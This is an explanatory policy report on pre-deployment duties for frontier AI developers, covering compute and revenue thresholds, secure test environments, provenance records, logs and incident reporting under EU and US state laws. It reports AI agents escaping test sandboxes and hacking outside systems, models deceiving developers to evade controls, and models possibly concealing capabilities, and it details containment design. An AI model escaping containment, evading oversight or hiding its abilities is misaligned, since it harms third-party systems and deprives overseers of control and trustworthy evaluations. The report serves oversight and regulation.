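# Pre-deployment duties for frontier AI developers: thresholds, secure environments, provenance records, incident logs and severe-failure reports

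## What the duties are and which laws already impose some of them

Pre-deployment duties apply to the developer of an AI model before anyone outside the company can use it. They fall on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four such duties recur in laws and proposals: train and test the model in a secure environment, record where it came from, log what it does, and report severe failures to a public authority. A severe failure here means an event that causes grave harm, a loss of control over the model, or the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model). The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted some of these duties, but none has enacted all four in full, and their laws have much the same gaps.

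### What can go wrong before release

A frontier model goes through training, evaluation and usually a period of internal use before its release. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its output. The model first learns to predict text. Later it attempts tasks, and a scoring program rewards its successes. If the developer wants an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools), these attempts involve running real code on real machines. In evaluation, staff and outside testers measure what the model can do. When they test dangerous skills such as hacking, they often switch off its safeguards to find the upper limit of its abilities. The company's internal use of the model, much of it for writing software, may last for months and may never lead to a release. Release gives the model to customers, or to everyone if the developer publishes the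 weights.

Outsiders mostly can't misuse a model until it is released, but other failures can happen earlier. The weights are worth stealing as soon as a good copy is saved. An agent under test already has tools and often some network connection, so a gap in the test environment's security can give it access to other people's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents got out this way in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California officials placed the event below their law's reporting threshold. A model in internal use can also access source code and passwords that customers never see.

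A law that starts at release misses all of this.

### What each duty gives an investigator

Suppose an agent under test breaks into another company's server, and an investigator turns up a week later.

By then, the secure environment has already limited how far the agent could get. It consists of the computers, networks and access rules that keep attackers away from the model and keep a model under test within its permitted bounds. It also determines where the evidence is. If all traffic has to leave through one gateway, the investigator knows where to look for a record of it, but usually nobody has recorded the traffic through an exit they didn't know about.

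Provenance records identify which system acted and document the data, code, parent models and training runs it came from. A developer has many versions of a model at any time. A training run produces multiple saved copies, and several of them may share a nickname inside the company. An investigator who reruns a test on the wrong copy may see nothing unusual and conclude that the fault has gone. The records also show which other models share a parent with the faulty one and may therefore share the fault.

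Logs are time-stamped records of what the system and its operators did. For an agent, the most important log is the transcript, which records the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results of one run. By comparing transcripts with network logs, the investigator can work out the order of events and check whether any staff noticed the break-in while it was happening.

A severe-failure report alerts an authority that can warn other possible victims, call in the police or ask the developer for more information. The report can be short. California's reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. A page is enough to raise an alarm but not to establish a cause, and an authority with no right to the underlying logs has only the developer's summary to go on. Log-keeping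 also depends partly on how the developer built the environment, because logs on a machine the agent has broken into may no longer be reliable.

### From the 2023 executive order to "trust but verify"

The US federal government acted first, with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It required companies training very large models to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 went further than the order, requiring developers to have cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down fully before training began. This is probably the nearest any American legislature has come to a firm secure-environment rule. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September,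 objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them. He instead had a group of experts write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Within weeks, Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, on the report's approach, which his press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called "trust, but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A briefing from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

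*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the technical expertise, but has them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The argument for this approach is that legislators don't yet know which rules are right. Writing detailed rules now may fix the wrong ones in place, while waiting may leave people exposed, so the first law should above all produce evidence for the next. Wiener himself now disagrees, at least about the result. According to Pho, he said after the Hugging Face intrusion that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

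As enacted, SB 53 specifies in detail what companies must publish but gives the state much less material to check those publications against. The missing material is mostly provenance records and logs.

### Which law imposes which duty

The table compares the laws, one bill and the companies' own practice with the four duties. "Partly" covers a range of cases, which the paragraphs below the table explain.

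| Law, bill or practice | Status in early December 2026 | Secure environment | Provenance | Logs | Reports of severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Partly: a binding cybersecurity duty, but no express rule in the Act on containing a model under test | Partly: documentation of data, training process and computing power | Partly: developers must track and document serious incidents; automatic logging is for "high-risk" systems only | Yes |
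| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Partly: large developers publish and follow their own practices | No | No | Yes, narrowly defined |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Partly, as in California | No | No | Yes, as in California |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Partly, from 2028 | No | No | Yes |
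| AI Incident Reporting Act (Representative Moran) | A bill, introduced 25 June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, more broadly defined |
| Companies' voluntary safety frameworks | Since 2023; they differ by company | Partly: each company sets its own level | No common rule | No common rule | No common rule |

The three state laws are closely related. New York's legislature passed a different RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated a replacement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the replacement's passage through March 2026. The replacement bill, posted on the New York State Senate's site, repeals the entire first version and substitutes a text that repeats long stretches of SB 53 word for word. According to a summary in the National Law Review, Illinois used the same outline and added yearly outside audits.

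All three laws handle security indirectly. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Because the company sets its own standards on these topics, one that promises little has little to comply with, although it must not make materially false statements about what it does. New York's wording is slightly firmer, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these matters, while California asks how they "approach" them. Neither law specifically addresses how test environments should be isolated.

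Companies had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and California's legislature cited the frameworks' unevenness as a reason for acting. SB 53 now legally requires large developers to have a framework and follow it, but lets them decide nearly everything in it.

The state laws require almost no provenance records. The transparency report that SB 53 requires at release lists the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar product facts, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Nothing in it would let an investigator tell one saved copy of a model from another. A separate California law, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which are useful to the public but too coarse to establish a model's provenance. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring technical documentation of where the training data came from,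 how the developer trained the model and how much computing power that took. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which developers can show that they comply with the Act, describes this documentation in more detail. But the Act binds companies that put a model on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for itself.

Of these duties, logging is the one existing law covers least. SB 53's only retention rule requires developers that redact published documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also requires developers' frameworks to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents (its term for the events they must report). That seems hard to do without records, but the law does not specify which records to keep or for how long. A newer California law, AB 1405, described in Mondaq's *California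 Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, will require AI auditors to keep their audit records for at least ten years once its rules take effect in 2029, but no such period applies to the logs an auditor would want to read.

The "yes" entries in the last column also need a caveat. In California and New York, two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury to have already occurred, and a third requires catastrophic harm to have occurred. A developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would therefore have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would drop the injury condition. According to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran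 introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would report any theft of weights and any attempt by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and the Commerce Department would decide which models are covered.

Despite these gaps, the state laws do impose some duties before release. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The duty to report critical safety incidents applies whether or not the model is on sale. New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company,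 its owners and its contact persons, but contains no information about the model.

### What may change

California's 2026 session appears to have left SB 53 largely unchanged. Mondaq's key takeaways include new laws on auditors and verification bodies but no change to SB 53. The larger uncertainty is federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has pushed for pre-emption through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

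The most important bill here is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits nationwide. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized". Democrats won both chambers in November, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026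 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan may proceed without him. Her new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released its full text, so it is not yet known whether it would require developers to keep logs or provenance records.

A floor would let a state add such a duty, but none is close to doing so. Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a frontier bill that he withdrew earlier in 2026, and his description of it follows the California pattern. He told a Washington panel that it covers published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

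The timing currently favours state law over the federal bills. New York's Act and the first parts of Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later. If Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act have not passed by then, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

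## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law on frontier developers needs a test for which developers it covers. If its duties apply before release, the test has to work early, ideally before training starts, when there is no model to examine. Legislators can base the test on the computing power used in training, the size of the company or the model's capabilities, or they can let a regulator decide case by case. The EU and the three American states all start from computing power, which a developer knows before it knows what the model can do.

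### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk" and applies its strictest duties to that model. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

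A developer can estimate the figure from two numbers it has to choose anyway. One is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights). The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies by every parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The European Commission's worked examples follow this rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes one for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the result of multiplying six by the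 number of parameters and the number of tokens.

Here is the rule applied to some invented models.

| Invented model | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU line? | Over the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same model after a further 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 3.6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
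| Sparse model, 50 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

A sparse model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. The sparse model in the table might store a trillion parameters and perform about as well as the 400-billion-parameter model, yet it falls below both thresholds.

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, when the model attempts tasks for rewards. California's definition, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, counts it together with the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data), but doesn't settle how to count it. The factor of 6 covers learning from a token, but in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate the tokens, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter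 model generates about 22 trillion tokens and learns from all of them, counting both steps gives the 7 × 10^25 in the table. Counting only the learning gives about 5.3 × 10^25, which brings the total to 8.9 × 10^25 and keeps the model under the states' line.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the hours its chips ran by the speed at which they ran. In another Commission example that PPC Land quotes, a model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations a second. That is roughly half the chip's rated maximum, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector could use this method to check a developer's figure against its bills for chips, cloud services and electricity.

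The main argument for using training compute as a threshold is convenience. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also acknowledge that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. For example, they set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

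### Who counts when one company builds on another's model

Many companies fine-tune a model with openly published weights instead of training one from scratch. If the law also counts the original developer's compute, a modest amount of extra training could make an ordinary business a frontier developer.

An article in Lawfare examines whether, under SB 53, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If it fine-tunes one for customer service and all the compute counts, Airbnb "might technically qualify as a frontier developer". If only the new compute counts, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build products on top of AI models, could fine-tune an open model close to the frontier and have no duties under the law. The statute's text leans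 towards the narrower count, since it refers to the computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", but its definition of the model includes the original training run. The article suggests counting all the compute and narrowing the definition of the developer.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines have fallback figures for companies that can't find out how much compute the original training used. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The rule is easy to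 apply, but training that uses far less than a third of the original compute can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard.

### Company revenue

In California, a company that crosses the compute threshold is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue, and must report critical safety incidents. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with added duties on safety frameworks and internal use, only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same revenue figure.

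Revenue is easy to check because companies keep accounts for tax and for their investors, and the legislature also wanted to spare small firms. It settled on the figure late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments made to meet opponents' objections. One raised the revenue threshold from 100 million dollars, and another removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

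Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Airbnb's revenue, for example, comes from holiday lets and doesn't reflect AI risk. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale may have no revenue, and under SB 53 it could train a model well past 10^26 FLOP without having to say how it protects the weights. The test also lags behind growth, since a company whose sales take off in January counts as large only the following year.

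The pending federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds a spending test. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a large frontier developer has had more than 50 million dollars in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least 1 billion dollars on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are 5 billion dollars in revenue and 10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier and welcomes the spending test as a fix for laboratories that have capital but no revenue. The fix is only partial, because the bill requires both revenue and spending for the higher tiers. A laboratory with no revenue would owe transparency and incident reports once it crossed the compute threshold, but it would need no safety framework or audit, even if it had spent 10 billion dollars.

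### Measured capability

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and the EU comes closest to writing that concern into law. In the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it is a harmless exception, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if tests show that it has the capabilities. The sparse model in the table could therefore fall under the EU's rules, but no state law could cover it.

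The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. On a literal reading, a model that can help with a biological weapon might no longer meet the definition once better models have overtaken it, even though it can still provide that help.

AI companies define capability thresholds in their own frameworks, by the harm a model could help cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels: "High", for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", for models that could open new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation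 and AI research. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for risks that are significant but not yet severe. One of these levels covers models that are stealthy enough and aware enough of their own situation that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

Some of these thresholds are easier to measure than others. Google's most demanding level for AI research is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google could at least establish whether a model can do this. Its level for hacking is a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The published level includes no figure for sufficient uplift or severe harm, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective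 analysis".

Vague thresholds are common in companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They looked for three linked commitments: a stated limit on acceptable risk, a measurable sign that a model is approaching that limit, and a protection that must be in place by then. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

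The reviewers based those scores on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria come from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, so the low scores partly reflect how new the AI industry is. Companies, including Google, have also revised their frameworks since the review, but the wording of Google's hacking threshold suggests that the criticism still applies.

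SB 53 holds large developers to the thresholds they write for themselves. If a threshold has no measurable condition, a regulator will find it hard to show that the company crossed it and failed to act.

Better wording would not solve every problem, because a test shows what a model did with the tester's instructions and tools, and someone else may get the model to do more. Google says its evaluations try to account for this. Stelling and colleagues also mention that a model might conceal what it can do. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

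### Designation by a regulator

A regulator can also name models individually. The European Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The Annex also includes the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page presents designation as a complement to the thresholds, for models that don't meet them but are equivalent to models that do.

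Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would determine coverage mainly by designation. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate models and developers under them. The bill could also cover companies that modify someone else's model, if the modification takes the model over a threshold. The Department would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading oversight or helping with cyberattacks.

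Designation can cover cases that a formula's drafters did not foresee, but the regulator has to know about the model. That is easy with a released model, but an unreleased one may be known only to its developer. Under Moran's bill, a developer has no duty to report what its model can do until the Department has designated it, so the Department would probably also have to set a numerical threshold or rely on developers to come forward. Designation is also open to argument and lobbying. The EU limits this by letting a developer request a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

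### The test comes before the protection

A rule that requires a secure environment only once a model has crossed a capability threshold would take effect just after the most dangerous test. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, staff give it tools and let it try, so the environment should already be strong enough to hold a model that can. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

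A compute threshold largely avoids this problem, because developers book their chips months ahead. SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training, if it "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can dispute the classification in the same notice, but according to the Commission's FAQ, the duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the arguments.

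However, a company might train the 400-billion-parameter model with no intention of going further, use it internally for six months, and then decide on a large round of reinforcement learning. California's law would apply only from that decision, even though the weights would have been worth stealing throughout those six months.

Developers can act before they know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They can forecast its capabilities by extending the trend from earlier, smaller models, though forecasts work better for average performance than for the particular skills that thresholds concern. They can also test saved copies during training. Google runs lighter checks on various copies when a post-training run (the training that follows the text-prediction stage) is complete, and a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. The full assessment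 can inform the release decision, but it comes late for deciding how to contain the model in the laboratory.

The other remedy is a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, designed to warn it before a model could reach a critical level between full assessments. The margin has to be wider when models improve faster. Suppose a company believes a model becomes dangerous when it solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks, and scores rise by up to 15 between assessments. The alert threshold then has to be 65 or lower. If scores start rising by up to 25, a threshold of 65 is too high, and the company must either lower it or test more often. Google's framework allows for both. It also allows the company to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge the critical level is still distant. That may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but an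 outsider would want to see the reasons.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and using the results of that examination to decide which protections a model needs. To solve the timing problem, the plan also needs a rule that every model the filter picks out gets a basic secure environment before anyone tests it for dangerous skills, and stronger protection if the tests go badly. The compute threshold can then be fairly low, because the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter has to do some testing but does not take on the full set of duties.

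### How well compute predicts danger

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger, older ones. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, or give a finished model more time to work on a problem, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute. If policymakers use compute at all, Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold as the field changes and combining it with other measures of risk.

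Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They don't treat compute as a measure of risk either, but value it because it is available early, is hard to fake and tracks the money a developer has to spend. The remaining disagreement is about how many dangerous models will fall below any compute threshold that is low enough to be useful without being too burdensome. If few do, the threshold works as a filter and covering some harmless models does little damage, but if many do, it gives false assurance.

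Over time, a fixed compute threshold will miss models as capable as those it was written for and catch companies that are no longer near the frontier. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that otherwise likes SB 53, points out that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in four years with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) observes that cheaper computing and more investment will also push more models over the threshold.

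Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the definition. The EU requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when needed to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes; the same late amendments removed an earlier plan to let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue do well on all three criteria but capability does badly, so the department will find it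 hard to recommend a capability test even if it agrees with Hooker.

The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the thresholds but never lower them, and I think most readers of the efficiency figures would call that a mistake.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the power to raise the thresholds as a way to fit them to the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Raising the thresholds does spare companies that have fallen behind the frontier. But when training becomes more efficient, dangerous models appear below the thresholds, and under this bill only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

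### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, that the law should apply to the company rather than to individual models. They suggested a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, possibly set at a billion dollars. A large developer works on many models and versions at once, and much of what can go wrong depends on practices across its laboratory, such as who can access the weights, what staff do with unreleased models, and whether anyone reads the logs.

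A company-level test suits pre-deployment duties well. Securing an environment means securing a building and a network, and a company that has to do this for its largest model will mostly use the same environment for its others. The test also removes the reason to argue about whether a late round of reinforcement learning has pushed a particular model's training compute over 10^26 operations. It can be applied before training starts because the company already exists.

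The main objection to a spending test is that a small company can build a dangerous model. If efficiency keeps improving, more small companies will be able to, and a spending test would miss them just as a compute threshold would. The test could also cover a large company that spends a billion dollars on systems that recommend films. Company-level rules can't entirely replace model-level ones, because an investigator still needs to know which model acted. The state laws already combine the two, since a company is covered because of its model, and the duty to have a framework then applies to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would change how companies come to be covered more than it would change their duties.

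### Smaller and open models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that all these tests are too narrow. They think an agent's danger depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it has, and training compute measures none of these. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded ones were for use in unconstrained environments. Once an open model's weights are public, the original developer can't see what happens to them, so a duty on that developer produces no reports. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, to the companies that build on a model and those that deploy it.

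Their most striking example is from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. This was a demonstration, not an attack, so how often anyone will use such models that way remains unknown. The result is still hard to reconcile with a law based on the assumption that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26 FLOP.

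In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. For now the law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with such models. The case for waiting is that extending the requirement would impose costs on small companies, and a regulator with a small staff could be overwhelmed by minor reports. The Hugging Face attack also came from a company well above the compute threshold, so covering more developers would have made no difference in that case.

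The cost argument is strong for some duties and weak for others. A secure environment that can hold a capable hacking agent is expensive, and a start-up fine-tuning a small model for customer service doesn't need one. A one-page report after a severe failure costs little, and most companies would never have to file one. A legislature could therefore require secure environments only from developers above a compute or spending threshold, and require incident reports from anyone whose model or agent causes a sufficiently grave event. This would address much of Matias and Zhang's concern without treating every user of an open model as a frontier developer.

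## Setting up a secure environment for training and testing

A secure environment should protect a model's weights from theft and contain the model during testing. Containment is the newer purpose. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) counts weight theft among "the usual risks" and adds that the company must now also deal with its own models hacking out of its systems.

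### Keeping thieves out and models in

During a test, the model's weights are usually on one set of servers, while the agent's commands run on another machine inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A thief would try to break into the servers to steal the weights, but a misbehaving agent can escape the sandbox while its weights stay on the servers.

Some measures therefore help with only one problem. Encrypting the saved copies of a model makes a stolen disk useless, but it doesn't limit what an agent does with its tools, because the model has to be decrypted to run. A prompt that lists the permitted targets may keep an agent from going after others, but it doesn't prevent theft of the model.

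Capping outbound traffic protects a model's weights well but does little to protect other companies from an agent. Suppose a developer caps a connection at one megabyte per second. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 800 gigabytes, so a thief would need more than nine days to copy them out, and somebody would probably notice. An agent needs to send only a few hundred bytes to log in to another company's server with a stolen password. Blocking the connection altogether protects both the weights and other companies.

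On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security played no part. If so, even perfect protection of the model weights would not have prevented the incidents.

### Stating the threat and choosing a level

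Before building the environment, a developer should write down what it has to withstand. Possible thieves range from petty criminals to intelligence services and include the developer's own staff. The environment also has to contain the most capable model anyone will run there, with the model's safeguards off.

The usual scale for rating protection against model weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each tied to a stronger attacker than the last.

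| Level | Attacker that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The right security level depends on who would want to steal the model. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, which suggests it needs SL4 or SL5.

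According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, no laboratory's actual security level is public. The speaker also mentions that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. The closest public substitute is a company's stated target, which may be higher than the level it has achieved. In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to stop most criminal groups but excluded the most sophisticated insiders and any state programme that singles out the company. That target is close to SL3.

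Estimates for SL5 are weaker still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns the level into requirements for AI data centres, is only in its first revision, and any price or completion date is close to a guess until the requirements settle. Lesser improvements already take a lot of staff. In a drive that began in April, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of its teams had met their goals by early summer, but Anthropic still overlooked the environments of outside evaluators.

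Securing the weights also leaves the company's methods unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a similar five-level scale for research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can reveal an important idea in a short conversation, so sandboxes and encryption can't fully contain these ideas.

RAND's scale for securing model weights grades protection against theft, but there is no equally established scale for containment. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the standard OpenAI set itself in October 2026, that the boundary should hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This aim is sensible, but it can be tested only if the developer specifies which agents will make the attempts, how many there will be and how long they will have.

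### Closing the exits

The safest starting point is to block every outbound connection and then allow the few that the work needs. Anthropic now does this on its computing clusters. For hacking evaluations, it also asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the API that the test software uses to query the model. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't access them.

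A secure environment needs more than one barrier. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration alone. In the technical report it published in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promises two separate layers of network control for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It also promises technical controls to stop a program from changing its own network boundary.

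The two layers need to fail independently. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. If one administrator's password controls both, anyone who obtains it can get past both, so the second layer adds very little protection.

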